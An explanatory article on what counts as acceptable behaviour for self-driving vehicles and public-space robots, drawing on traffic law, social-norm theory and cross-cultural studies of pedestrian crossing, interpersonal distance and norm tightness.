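# How machines should behave in public space, and why it differs between cultures

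## What does acceptable behaviour in public mean for a machine?

Self-driving vehicles, delivery and cleaning robots, and other machines that steer themselves now share streets, pavements, stations and airports with the public. Much of their engineering aims to avoid collisions, but acceptable behaviour requires more. A robot can cross a crowded hall without touching anyone and still block a doorway, cut between a parent and a child, or leave people guessing who should go first. Researchers in robotics, philosophy, sociology and law study what people expect of machines in such places. These expectations differ between countries, and also between a nursery and an office in the same street.

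A self-driving vehicle has no human driver ready to take over. Lena Fiedler, a robot ethics researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, writes in her essay *What's appropriate?!* that robots in public places mostly do one of three jobs. Maintenance robots pick up litter, mow lawns or patrol buildings, guide robots lead people through airports and museums, and delivery robots carry goods. A guide robot has to address people to do its work, but a delivery robot or a floor cleaner does not. Most of the people who meet a delivery robot or a floor cleaner are bystanders, who share a place with the machine without using it.

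Some researchers prefer to call passers-by "incidentally copresent persons", meaning people who simply "happen to be there", a phrase that Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) cite. The usual models of technology acceptance measure whether a person finds a product useful and easy to use and intends to use it, but a passer-by, unlike a customer, has no such intention. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) therefore measure "existence acceptance", a person's passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space. They surveyed people on whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city.

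Bystanders also cannot switch the machine off. At the large European airport that Brown, Pelikan and Broth studied in *Walking with Robots* (2026), cleaning staff start the floor-mopping robots and work alongside them, but a passenger who finds one in the way can do little except wait or walk round it. Designers cannot count on people to watch the machine and work out what it will do next. In the street trial reported in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), most passers-by did not notice the robot.

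### Law, convention, social norm and moral norm

Four faults can make a machine's behaviour unacceptable. In *Social rules for agent systems*, Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020) distinguish the types of rule behind these faults and complain that most work on software agents handles only one type at a time.

A law is written down, carries stated penalties and binds everyone, whether or not others obey it. In Britain, a self-driving vehicle breaks the law if it fails to give way to someone walking on a zebra crossing, a striped crossing without signals. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on 20 self-driving systems that researchers monitored at a national competition in China, with simulated traffic overlaid on real roads. More than half failed to yield properly to others with priority, a category that included emergency vehicles and oncoming traffic as well as pedestrians at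 marked crossings.

A convention solves a coordination problem in one of several equally good ways. Keeping right on the pavement is no better than keeping left, so long as everyone picks the same side. Mellema and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher David Lewis. A pattern of behaviour is a convention in a group if it is common knowledge in the group that everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided the others do. A delivery robot that keeps left where people keep right breaks a convention, which may not offend anybody but forces people to dodge the robot.

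A social norm is a shared expectation about how to act in a situation, which people maintain by following it, approving when others do and disapproving when they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to conform when they believe that others conform and that others think people should. Such norms cover how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk. Another is that pedestrians do not walk through the middle of a group walking together. It is rude for a cleaning robot to drive between two friends in conversation, even if it breaks no law and hits no one.

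A moral norm is one that people think applies whatever the local custom is, usually because breaking it harms or wrongs someone. Fiedler imagines a robot that adapts its speech to the person in front of it, addressing elderly women in German and assuming that a person of colour speaks English. That assumption treats someone as a foreigner because of their skin colour, even if the designer meant well and the guess is usually right, and it would do so even in a town where no bystander objected.

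These faults need different fixes. A developer can look up a law, and can often learn a convention, such as which side to walk on, by watching people. Copying what people do is a much worse guide to moral norms, because the behaviour copied may itself be wrong.

One act can fall under several of these rules at once, and a rule's status can change over time. Mellema and colleagues give the example of keeping right in a busy pedestrian street. This habit becomes a convention once people notice that they bump into each other less. It may then become a social norm, as shown when someone walking alone in the middle of the night still keeps right.

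Rules can also conflict. Fiedler points out that mobile robots in traffic may use sound only as a warning unless they have a special permit, so a robot without one breaks the law if it politely greets a pedestrian aloud. In Britain only pedestrians may use the pavement, but a human driver might well drive onto it to let an ambulance through. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked in a consultation that opened in 2018 whether self-driving vehicles should ever do this. According to IAM RoadSmart's *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), 56% of respondents accepted it for emergency vehicles and 52% accepted it to avoid an accident. Most thought it never acceptable to edge through pedestrians in a way that put them at risk. People who answer legal consultations are not a cross-section of the public, so the exact percentages matter less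 than the fact that many people who had thought about the question wanted to allow some departures from the rules but not others.

### Why context is wider than nationality

Acceptable behaviour for a machine depends only partly on the country it is in. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists culture as one of several forms of context, and most of its examples would apply even within a single building. A robot may drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office with an identical floor plan. People accept a robot coming closer to them as a space fills up. A hospital robot can put speed ahead of politeness when it is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, but not when it is delivering the post.

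Acceptable behaviour also depends on the machine's role and on who is present. Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should keep further from people than a guide robot, whose job is to be near them. Fiedler gives the example of a Berlin park where two elderly women chat on one bench while teenagers drink and play loud music on the next. The same robot might have to deal with both groups.

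Time of day changes what a person's behaviour means. *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)*, in Britain's official guide for road users, the Highway Code, advises people to cross near a street light at night if there is no pedestrian crossing nearby. Someone standing under a lamp at 11 pm is therefore a little more likely to be about to cross than someone in the same spot at noon.

Francis and colleagues argue that a robot should pursue seven things alongside its own task: safety, comfort, legibility (moving so that others can tell where it is going), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding of others, and initiative in preventing problems. Their eighth principle, context, determines how much weight each of the other seven gets. The emergency robot and the post robot have the same goals, but politeness counts for less in the emergency. Francis and colleagues give no method for finding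 the weights, and they concede that it remains difficult to define context precisely enough for a robot to respond to it.

### Social awareness

Social awareness is a machine's ability to perceive people, infer what they intend and expect, and act in a way they find appropriate. A machine can be good at one of these and poor at another.

In the airport study, Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video of two robotic cleaning systems working among passengers, and looked for moments of trouble. They judged the robots technically proficient. Trouble arose because the robots missed how people adjust to each other as they walk, who is with whom, and what a given spot is for. For example, standing in front of a counter is different from standing behind it, but the two positions may look similar on a map of obstacles. Six hours at one airport cannot show how common such trouble is, and the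 researchers did not set out to measure that.

Perception alone would not have fixed these problems. When a parent and a small child walk a few metres apart, other pedestrians see at once that the two belong together and go around them. A robot might locate both people to the centimetre but fail to infer that they are together, and drive between them because the gap is wide enough for its body.

A machine that has detected everyone around it can still choose the wrong action. Brown and colleagues describe a "halting problem" in robots and self-driving cars. The machine stops suddenly, and the people nearby cannot tell whether it is giving way to them or has stopped for some other reason. They hesitate too, and everybody is briefly stuck. Stopping is often the cautious way to avoid a collision, but other people still have to interpret it.

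### The pedestrian at the kerb

A pedestrian stands at the kerb of a road without traffic signals. A self-driving vehicle with nobody at the wheel approaches. Should it stop?

Acceptable behaviour in public most obviously means obeying the traffic code. In Britain, what the code requires depends on exactly where the kerb is. The duties below come from the Highway Code's *Introduction* and its rules for pedestrians.

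| Where the pedestrian is | Driver's duty to give way | Advice to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Already on a zebra crossing | MUST give way | Keep looking and listening |
| Waiting at a zebra crossing | Should give way | Wait until traffic has stopped or the road is clear |
| Waiting to cross a side road that the vehicle is turning into | Should give way | Look out for turning traffic |
| Waiting on a stretch with no crossing or junction | None in the priority rule (H2) | Let traffic pass and wait for a safe gap |

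Disobeying a rule worded with "MUST" in capitals is a criminal offence. Ignoring a "should" rule is not an offence in itself, though a court may count it as evidence when deciding liability. A vehicle that obeyed only the "MUST" rules could drive past nearly everyone waiting at an unsignalled kerb. Programming it to stop for anyone near the road would not work well either, because some of those people are waiting for a bus. On the open stretch in the last row, such a vehicle would wait for a pedestrian to cross, while a pedestrian following the official advice would wait for the vehicle to pass.

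People's expectations at the kerb depend on what drivers do, which often differs from what the rules require. *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions* (Poulter, O'Toole and Christie, 2026) cites an observational study in London by O'Toole and colleagues, which found that 31% of drivers turning off a main road complied with the 2022 rule on giving way at side roads. A Londoner waiting at a side road therefore has good reason to assume that the next car will not stop.

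Road markings can change what people expect of drivers even when the law stays the same. Poulter and colleagues showed 584 British drivers photographs of junctions, for a second and a half each, and asked how likely they would be to give way. Some photographs showed plain white stripes across the side road without the flashing beacons of an official zebra crossing. The law doesn't require drivers to stop at such stripes, but the drivers said they would be more likely to give way there and were more inclined to think that the pedestrian had priority. They were responding to pictures, and may be less willing to give way on the road. Still, a vehicle programmed with the legal definition of a zebra crossing would ignore stripes that a pedestrian standing beside them would probably take into account.

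Even a clear duty to give way leaves open how to do it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a driving program that had learned in simulation, with no reward for how it treated pedestrians. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian in those scenes walked out onto the crossing, the program stopped in front of the crossing only 14% of the time. In another 71%, it drove over the crossing behind the pedestrian. The paper counts both as yielding, but someone with a child trailing a few steps behind might not consider the second to be giving way.

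Hong Kong Transport Department's *Using zebra crossings* advises pedestrians to take a small step onto the crossing, if necessary, to show drivers that they want to cross. Traffic need not stop before then. The department's guidance for drivers, *Zebra Crossing Light*, tells them not to wave pedestrians across, because another vehicle may be coming. This seems to count against a self-driving vehicle using an external display (lights, text or sounds for people outside) to invite people to walk. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models understand regional driving, uses almost the same kerb scene for six countries. Its expected action for Britain is an early, slow stop. For India, the expected action differs between law and practice: the law requires the driver to yield, but in practice the driver should slow down and be assertive in mixed traffic. These labels are the test designers'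 own, not measurements of how people drive.

The UK government proposes that automated vehicles should do more than obey the law. Compliance with traffic law and the Highway Code is one of ten draft safety principles in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under others, a vehicle should drive in ways that people outside it can predict, show consideration towards children, older adults and disabled people, and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. The last principle matters because a vehicle that recognised waiting children less reliably than adults might commit no offence on any one street and still wrong children as a group.

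The draft also includes a condition that any records of human driving developers rely on should come from drivers who follow traffic rules. If those rules include the advisory ones, the condition would exclude most of the turns in the London study. A vehicle built on the remaining data would stop at side roads where pedestrians have learned that cars do not stop. Its designers would have to work out how those pedestrians will interpret a stopped car with nobody inside.

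## Why does acceptable behaviour differ from place to place?

Pedestrians at London side roads have learned that most turning drivers will not stop for them, but pedestrians in another city may have learned the opposite, even if the law there is the same. Some of these differences are accidents of history. Others reflect how strictly people enforce their customs, or how the road was built.

### Two equally good customs

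Two people walk towards each other on a narrow pavement. If both keep to their left they pass smoothly, and the same goes if both keep to their right. If one keeps left and the other right, they end up face to face. Game theorists would write the situation like this, with your payoff first and the other person's second:

| | Other person keeps left | Other person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
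| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that a share *p* of the people in a town keep left. A newcomer who meets them at random scores *p* on average by keeping left and 1 − *p* by keeping right, so keeping left is better once *p* is above 0.5. If 60% of the town keeps left, the newcomer scores 0.6 by keeping left and 0.4 by keeping right. Each person who joins the majority raises *p*, until everyone keeps left. Below 0.5, the same process leads everyone to keep right. At exactly 0.5, neither side is better, but one extra person keeping left is enough to move the town towards that custom. Only the two customs that everyone follows are stable, and the game gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

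If a robot that works well in a town where people keep right is moved to a town where 95% keep left, it will be on the wrong side in 95 out of 100 encounters, and better sensors would not help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out David Lewis's 1969 definition of convention in full. The definition also requires that there be another pattern everyone would prefer to follow if nearly everyone else did, which explains why places differ. Lewis required more than a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. When nearly everyone conforms, people must also want anyone remaining to conform. This is why a robot on the wrong side annoys people who are following the convention themselves.

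Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional. Engineers who have only lived where people keep to the right could be similarly unaware of the alternative, and might never think to add a setting for which side a machine keeps to.

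Unlike passing on the pavement, some coordination problems have solutions that favour one party. At a doorway, each person may prefer to go first, although both would rather go second than block each other. Likewise, "pedestrians wait for cars" and "cars wait for pedestrians" are both stable customs that prevent collisions, but pedestrians do much better under the second. A later section discusses whether a machine should follow the first.

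### What people expect of each other

People give up nothing by keeping left, but people who queue for a bus give up whatever they could gain by pushing in. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Cristina Bicchieri uses this kind of difference to separate conventions, such as keeping left, from social norms, such as queuing. Social norms deal with situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint.

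The two beliefs behind a social norm described in the previous section are what she calls an empirical expectation (that enough other people follow the rule) and a normative expectation (that enough of them think one should). Some people also need the threat of punishment. If either expectation disappears, so does the wish to conform. Drivers who would happily give way at a side road if others did may therefore drive on because they have seen others do so.

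On Bicchieri's account, a norm can exist where hardly anyone follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if their expectations were met. Two cities could have the same law and equally considerate drivers, and still differ because drivers in one expect less of each other. To find out whether London is such a city, a researcher would have to do more than count the cars that stop. They would also have to ask drivers what they believe about other drivers, and what they would do if they believed something else.

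Bicchieri describes norms that most people privately dislike but keep following because each person mistakes the others' obedience for approval. Some norms are also hard for a newcomer to see. A newcomer may notice that people don't stare at strangers, but can't be sure from this that there is a rule against it. Bicchieri thinks we learn such rules only by trial and error.

### Approval and disapproval

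In the passing game, somebody has to decide in advance that a smooth pass is worth 1 and a blocked one 0. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, try to explain norms without such payoffs. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, models a person as something like a large language model, a program that continues a text with whatever is likely to come next. People in effect ask themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation, and then they do it. This would explain why the person from the previous section keeps right on an empty street at night, which the passing game can't explain because there is nobody to pass.

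The theory defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared among people who are mostly strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. Friends can work out their own rules, such as taking turns to pay for dinner, but one person acting alone cannot change how strangers treat each other.

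Sanctions also teach onlookers. When a passenger glares at someone shouting into a phone on a bus, everyone who sees the glare learns that shouting into a phone is unacceptable there. On this theory, acceptable behaviour differs between two cities because their residents have seen different precedents and sanctions.

In March 2026, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues published a more formal version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, in which they set out to explain five regularities.

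| Regularity | Example | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Context dependence | Loud speech is welcome outdoors and rude in a cinema | The situation and the person's role both shape the prediction of what to do |
| Arbitrariness | Greeting people with a handshake | Almost any precedent can take hold, and so can almost any pattern of disapproval |
| Automaticity | People lower their voices indoors without thinking about it | Repetition turns a norm into a habit that needs no reasoning |
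| Change over time | Mask-wearing spread fast in the COVID-19 pandemic | Everyone who switches adds a precedent for the next person |
| Sanctioning | Smiles, gossip, prison | Norms are, by definition, what sanctions support |

Some of the theory's predictions are testable. Populations should tend to keep their existing norms, and newcomers should learn them by watching who gets approval or disapproval. A person should become more likely to adopt a new behaviour as more of the precedents they remember point to it. People should keep following norms they can't put into words, such as how close to stand when talking, even when distracted, and those norms should change only through repetition, not argument. Evidence against the theory would include newcomers who watched months of consistent disapproval without adapting, or people who permanently changed their conversational distance after reading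 one persuasive leaflet. The fifth regularity can't be tested, because it is part of the definition.

The main alternatives are rational-choice theories, in which people compare the consequences of their options and choose the best. Leibo and colleagues accept that these theories can explain many of the same facts, but argue that their own is simpler because it needs only one mechanism. Rational-choice theories need both a drive to maximise something and a list of what each person values, which has to be put in by hand. But a network that has learned from a whole culture's writing also contains a vast amount of unexplained detail, so it is not obvious that their theory is simpler.

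In an experiment by Centola and colleagues (2018), a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority grew to around 25% of the group. In the passing game, a newcomer should switch only once the minority reaches 50%. The experiment involved people, not robots, but it suggests a large fleet of machines on a quiet pavement might change the local custom without being in the majority.

The theory is much less useful for predicting which norms a particular city will have. If nearly any precedent can take hold, only the city's history can explain which ones did.

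### Tight and loose cultures

One attempt to find a pattern in the differences looks at how strict norms are, whatever their content. The psychologist Michele Gelfand (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, calls a nation tight if it has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and loose if it has weak norms and more tolerance. She and a large international team surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. (They counted Hong Kong and the two former halves of Germany separately.)

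The team measured tightness with six statements, including "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." People in some countries tend to agree with any survey statement or to pick extreme answers. To correct for this, the team subtracted each person's average answer across the whole survey. Pakistan was tightest at 12.3, followed by Malaysia at 11.8 and India at 11.0. Ukraine was loosest at 1.6. Norway (9.5) scored above Japan (8.6), and the Netherlands scored only 3.3, so the scores do not divide neatly into East and West.

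Respondents also rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as eating, singing and arguing, were in 15 situations, including on a bus, in a lift, in a public park and on a city pavement. People in tighter nations considered fewer behaviours appropriate. The correlation was 0.55, so tightness accounts for roughly 30% of the variation between nations in how restrictive everyday situations are.

Gelfand argues that threats make coordination more valuable. A society facing floods, invasion, disease or crowding needs people to act together, so it becomes tighter, meaning less forgiving of those who don't. After allowing for national wealth, tightness correlated with population density in the year 1500 (0.77), natural disasters (0.47), threats from neighbouring states between 1918 and 2001 (0.41) and historical disease (0.36). It also correlated with autocratic government (0.47) and keeping the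 death penalty (0.60). The correlation with national population density in 2000 was only 0.31, which could well be due to chance.

These are correlations across about 30 data points, and the team tested dozens of such correlations. Gelfand accepts that causation probably runs in both directions, since strict institutions also keep norms strict. The samples were also small and local. Britain's score comes from 185 people in Brighton, about half of them students.

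The most useful figure in the study for a robot designer may be that only about 13% of the variation in people's answers to the tightness questions lay between nations. The rest was between people in the same nation, though some of that will be noise in the answers. For ratings of behaviour in particular situations, the share between nations was 31%. Nationality matters, but it is a poor guide to any one passer-by. Regions within a country differ too. According to the editorial *Sociocultural changes and adaptation*, Chua and colleagues found differences among 31 Chinese provinces, with tighter norms in highly urbanised places such as Beijing and Shanghai.

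*Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (2026) reports experiments in which hearing what others do or think did not make people in tighter nations conform more readily than people elsewhere. The researchers used self-reported tightness for 42 countries and then an alternative index for 51, which counts a country as tight if its people's values and behaviour vary little. With the alternative index, the one significant effect was that people in tighter countries conformed less, and it disappeared once the researchers added control variables. A high tightness score is therefore weak grounds for expecting people to adjust quickly to a new rule about robots.

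A more recent survey suggests that a society's strictness depends on the kind of behaviour. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 of Gelfand's situations. They also measured whether people in each society put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Societies that did so were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people see as vulgar, but less permissive about behaviour that bothers others in a particular situation. If that carries over to machines, people in a generally permissive country may have less patience with a robot that blocks the pavement than people in a stricter one.

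This is also a problem for a strong version of the claim that norms are arbitrary, because people's objections follow a pattern. Norms also changed over twenty years in the 26 societies that both surveys covered, becoming more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Over half of Eriksson's respondents were students, so the results may represent young people better than the full range of people a robot will meet.

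### Culture or infrastructure?

Visitors to a busy city often describe how boldly people cross the road there. Even if people were the same everywhere, differences in traffic would change how long they had to wait to cross. If cars pass at random, at a rate of *q* per second, and a pedestrian wants a gap of *g* seconds, the average wait is (e^(qg) − qg − 1)/q seconds.

On a quiet street with 300 cars an hour, someone who wants a six-second gap to cross waits about 2 seconds on average. With 1,800 cars an hour, the same person waits about 32 seconds, or about 9 seconds if they accept a four-second gap. Many people would accept the shorter gap, and a visitor from the quiet street might attribute this to national character rather than traffic.

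With a traffic light a little way up the busy street, the same 1,800 cars may arrive in bunches with long gaps in between. Pedestrians can then wait for each bunch to pass, and they will look patient and law-abiding even though their culture hasn't changed.

This example is only arithmetic, but there is evidence that people respond to layout this way. In the photograph experiment described earlier, British drivers said they would be more likely to give way where the road had painted stripes, even though the stripes had no legal force. Someone comparing a town that paints such stripes with one that doesn't might conclude that drivers in the first town are more polite.

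The mix of traffic matters as well. Where motorbikes, carts and buses share a lane, a driver who waits for a clear space may never move, so edging forward becomes normal and other people learn to expect it. Enforcement also matters, because pedestrians have more reason to step onto a crossing if they trust the police to fine drivers who ignore it.

Roads and fines don't fully explain why behaviour differs between cultures. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity protected them from parking enforcement until 2002. They all parked in the same city, mostly in the same part of Manhattan, and none had to pay, yet those from countries that rank high for corruption ran up significantly more unpaid violations. Diplomats are hardly typical of their countries, and parking is a small part of street behaviour,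 but the difference appeared with the street and the enforcement held constant.

That difference may have started with enforcement. People who grow up where officials ignore the rules without consequence have little reason to expect anyone to follow them, and they can go on expecting rule-breaking after moving to a city where most people comply. In Bicchieri's terms, roads and police shape what people expect of each other, and those expectations can persist after the conditions change.

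Researchers can separate the two causes by observing behaviour when only one of them changes. If pedestrians on a busy street start waiting for longer gaps within weeks of a new traffic light being installed, they had accepted short gaps mostly because of the traffic. If people who moved from that street to a quiet town still dart between cars years later, they brought the habit with them. Most studies of street behaviour make only a single comparison of two countries, which cannot separate the two causes.

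## How differently do people walk, keep distance and cross roads around the world?

Dashboard camera videos that drivers post on YouTube let researchers compare how pedestrians cross roads in far more than two countries at a time. For *Pedestrian Planet*, Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy (2025) gathered 4,122 hours of this footage from 233 countries and territories. They used software to measure how long pedestrians waited before stepping out and how fast they then walked. These pedestrians were dealing with human drivers, and the next section covers how people react to machines.

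### Crossings on dashcam video

An object-detection program called YOLO draws a box round each person and vehicle in a frame, and a second program follows each box from frame to frame. A person counts as crossing if their box moves from the left 45% of the picture to the right 45%, or the other way. Further filters are meant to remove cyclists, motorcyclists and people who only seemed to cross because the car was turning.

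Because video has no built-in scale, Alam and colleagues estimated distances from pedestrians' heights on screen, assuming that each person was of average height for their country. If that average is 1.70 m and a person is 170 pixels tall, each pixel represents 1 cm, so a person who moves 400 pixels sideways in four seconds is walking at 1 m/s. In the same country, this method would overestimate the speed of a child 1.30 m tall by about 30%. This may partly explain why countries with younger populations had higher measured speeds, though young people do also walk faster than old people.

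To measure hesitation, the program checks three times a second whether the person has moved. The time they stand still before crossing is their crossing initiation time. The measure leaves out anyone who stood for less than a second. It also misses any waiting before the car was close enough for the camera to pick the person out. A short time could therefore mean that the person hesitated little or that they had already been waiting for a while.

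Only 124 of the 233 countries and territories had enough footage and enough usable crossings to analyse. They supplied 109,245 crossings, but very unevenly. The United States had 708 hours of video, while Niger had 39 minutes. With each country counted equally, people took an average of 3.18 seconds to start crossing and walked at an average of 1.20 m/s. People in Qatar took longest to start, at 6.44 seconds. People in China started soonest, at 1.61 seconds, and also walked fastest, at 1.69 m/s.

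Nothing the researchers tested explains these differences well. Where people hesitated longer, they also walked slightly more slowly, but the correlation was only −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The correlations of speed with income inequality (−0.19) and with road deaths (0.18) were just as weak. With 124 pairs of values, two unrelated variables will show a correlation that far from zero by chance about one time in twenty, and the researchers compared all 136 possible pairs of 17 variables.

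Two countries can also have nearly the same average for different reasons. Pedestrians took an average of 3.42 seconds to start crossing in Bangladesh and 3.40 in the Netherlands. Dutch pedestrians often have a marked crossing and priority over cars. In Bangladesh, where many roads have no crossings, people look for a gap in the traffic and sometimes stop halfway to let a vehicle pass. A vehicle programmed only with the average would predict the same behaviour in both countries.

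### How stable are the rankings?

An earlier version of the same study, Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy's preprint of *Pedestrian Planet* (2025), named entirely different countries as the extremes.

| | Preprint | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories analysed | 133 | 124 |
| Hours of video | 1,609 | 3,389 |
| Speeds kept | Up to 1.42 m/s | 0.5 to 2.5 m/s |
| Average speed | 0.81 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
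| Fastest walkers | San Marino, 1.14 m/s | China, 1.69 m/s |
| Slowest walkers | Angola, 0.41 m/s | Chile, 0.88 m/s |
| Average time to start | 3.31 s | 3.18 s |
| Slowest to start | Bulgaria, 10.50 s | Qatar, 6.44 s |
| Quickest to start | Turkmenistan, 1.09 s | China, 1.61 s |
| Correlation of speed with time to start | −0.54 | −0.18 |

Part of the change comes from a filter that the preprint used to exclude skateboarders and cyclists. It discarded all speeds above 1.42 m/s, which is only a brisk walk, so no country could have averaged 1.69. Such a filter lowers the average most in places where people walk fastest, so it can change the countries' ranking as well as lower all their averages. Chile's average was higher than Germany's in the preprint (0.78 against 0.72 m/s) but much lower in the final paper (0.88 against 1.10).

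Waiting times also changed between the preprint and the final paper, though the speed filter has less to do with them. In the preprint, the time Brazilians took to start crossing differed by only 0.024 seconds between day and night. In the final paper, the difference was 3.31 seconds, the largest of any country. Within Europe, the correlation between speed and time to start was −0.74 in the preprint, which attributed it to careful and deliberate pedestrians, but 0.08 in the final paper.

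Some errors remain in the final version. Alam and colleagues checked the two fastest crossings in the data, in Johannesburg and Cebu City, and found that neither person had crossed in front of the car. The camera had turned while they were walking nearby. The researchers also concede their figures for some countries disagree with earlier published measurements.

The worldwide average time to start crossing barely changed between the two versions, so it may be roughly right. A single country's place in the ranking is much less trustworthy and is not a sound basis for setting a vehicle's behaviour. *Understanding global pedestrian behaviour in 4965 cities with dashcam videos on YouTube* (Alam, Martens and colleagues, 2026), a larger version, uses 12,260 hours of video from 238 countries and territories. It reports statistically significant links between pedestrian behaviour and a city's economic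 output, road deaths, inequality, traffic, age and literacy. But with this much data even tiny differences become significant, and more footage doesn't correct a measurement scale that is wrong for children. A simple check of the rankings would be to split each country's videos into two random halves, rank the countries on each half, and see whether the results agree.

### Red lights in Strasbourg and Nagoya

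Fixed cameras can cover only a few places, but they can record what the traffic light is showing. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed three signalled crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya, for six hours each. Across a sample of 5,445 crossings, people crossed on red 41.9% of the time in Strasbourg and 2.1% in Nagoya. Many of the pedestrians in the sample had arrived on green and had no opportunity to break the rule. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3% in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya crossed before the light changed.

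The roads do not explain the gap. People crossed on red less often on roads with more lanes. The widest road was in Nagoya, but the other three Nagoya sites were no wider than the narrower Strasbourg ones. The speed limit was 50 km/h at every site. The study did not compare fines, policing or how drivers behave, all of which could matter.

Pelé, Deneubourg and Sueur (2018) report in *Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossings* that people in Strasbourg crossed at any time during a red light of about 80 seconds. The few people who crossed on red in Nagoya did so only in roughly the last four seconds, once the drivers' light had turned amber. A driver with a green light could therefore expect to meet pedestrians at any point in Strasbourg, but almost never in Nagoya.

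Pedestrians also copy each other. Twice as many people in Strasbourg as in Nagoya followed someone who was crossing on red. To find out how followers decided, Pelé and colleagues timed 2,568 of them on video, at green and red lights. They then compared these times with computer simulations in which each waiting person had some probability of stepping out at every moment. In the version of the simulation that fitted Strasbourg, the probability at a red light was

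λ + *Ck*

where λ is the person's own inclination to go, *k* is the number of people already crossing, and *C* is how strongly each of them attracts others. Nagoya needed a different formula,

λ + *Ck*/*n*

where *n* is the number of people waiting. If two people step out, a bystander in Strasbourg feels the same pull whether three or ten others are standing at the kerb. In Nagoya the pull is less than a third as strong with ten people waiting as with three.

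Pelé and colleagues think that people in Japan fear criticism from others more than they fear a fine. This would fit the theory that disapproval keeps norms in place, and there is some indirect support for it. In the team's earlier study of people crossing with nobody close by, 67% in France and 6.9% in Japan crossed on red. With other people around, the rates were about a third lower in France and more than two thirds lower in Japan. But this compares two separate studies, and the researchers watched pedestrians without asking what they believed others would think. Under Bicchieri's account, researchers would need to ask that before calling the difference a social norm.

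The field observations give another reason to doubt the dashcam ranking of crossing speeds, although one city per country is not enough to establish national speeds. In the dashcam data, people crossed at 1.14 m/s in France and 0.88 m/s in Japan, one of the lowest speeds of any country. In the field observations, which timed 20 pedestrians at each site, site averages ranged from 0.96 to 1.11 m/s in Strasbourg and from 0.98 to 1.15 m/s in Nagoya, with no significant difference between the sites.

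### Four public squares

Most robots in public places will spend more time among people strolling or sitting than among people crossing roads. In *A cross-cultural study to identify social behaviours of pedestrians*, Askarizad, Lamíquiz-Daudén and colleagues (2025) watched people in four famous squares: Naghshe Jahan Square in Isfahan, Iran; Plaza Mayor in Madrid, Spain; the Bastione di Saint Remy in Cagliari, Italy; and King George Square in Brisbane, Australia. They mapped where people sat, stood, talked and ate on weekday evenings, and traced the routes of eight men and eight women in each square.

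People in Isfahan often walked and picnicked on the garden areas, although the paving and edging marked separate walkways. In Madrid, they gathered around the cafés under the arcades. In Brisbane, many avoided the communal seating where homeless people had settled. The researchers also ran a simulation in which virtual pedestrians moved according to what they could see. The simulated routes matched the real ones well in three squares. In Cagliari, however, the virtual pedestrians walked through the middle, while real visitors headed for the terrace at the edge, which has a view over the city.

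These observations are weak evidence about national culture. Sixteen people per country is a tiny sample, and all four squares are tourist attractions, so some of the people traced in Madrid were not from Spain. The squares also differ in shade, seating and cafés, any of which could explain where people chose to sit. The observations are more useful for showing robot designers that a floor plan is not enough to predict where people will be. A cleaning robot that treated the lawns in Isfahan as empty space would run into people having picnics.

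### Distance from strangers

In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall divided the world into "contact" cultures, where people stand close and touch often, and "noncontact" cultures, where they don't. He put southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries in the first group, and North America, northern Europe and Asia in the second. In the largest test of this idea, *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) questioned 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants saw two human figures at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 cm, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come before a conversation felt uncomfortable. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them.

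Preferred distances from other people differed significantly between countries. For each extra degree Celsius in a place's average temperature, people wanted strangers about 0.8 cm closer and people they were emotionally close to about 1.3 cm further away. Wealth, collectivism, disease and population growth had no detectable effect. Women preferred to keep strangers nearly 4 cm further away than men did.

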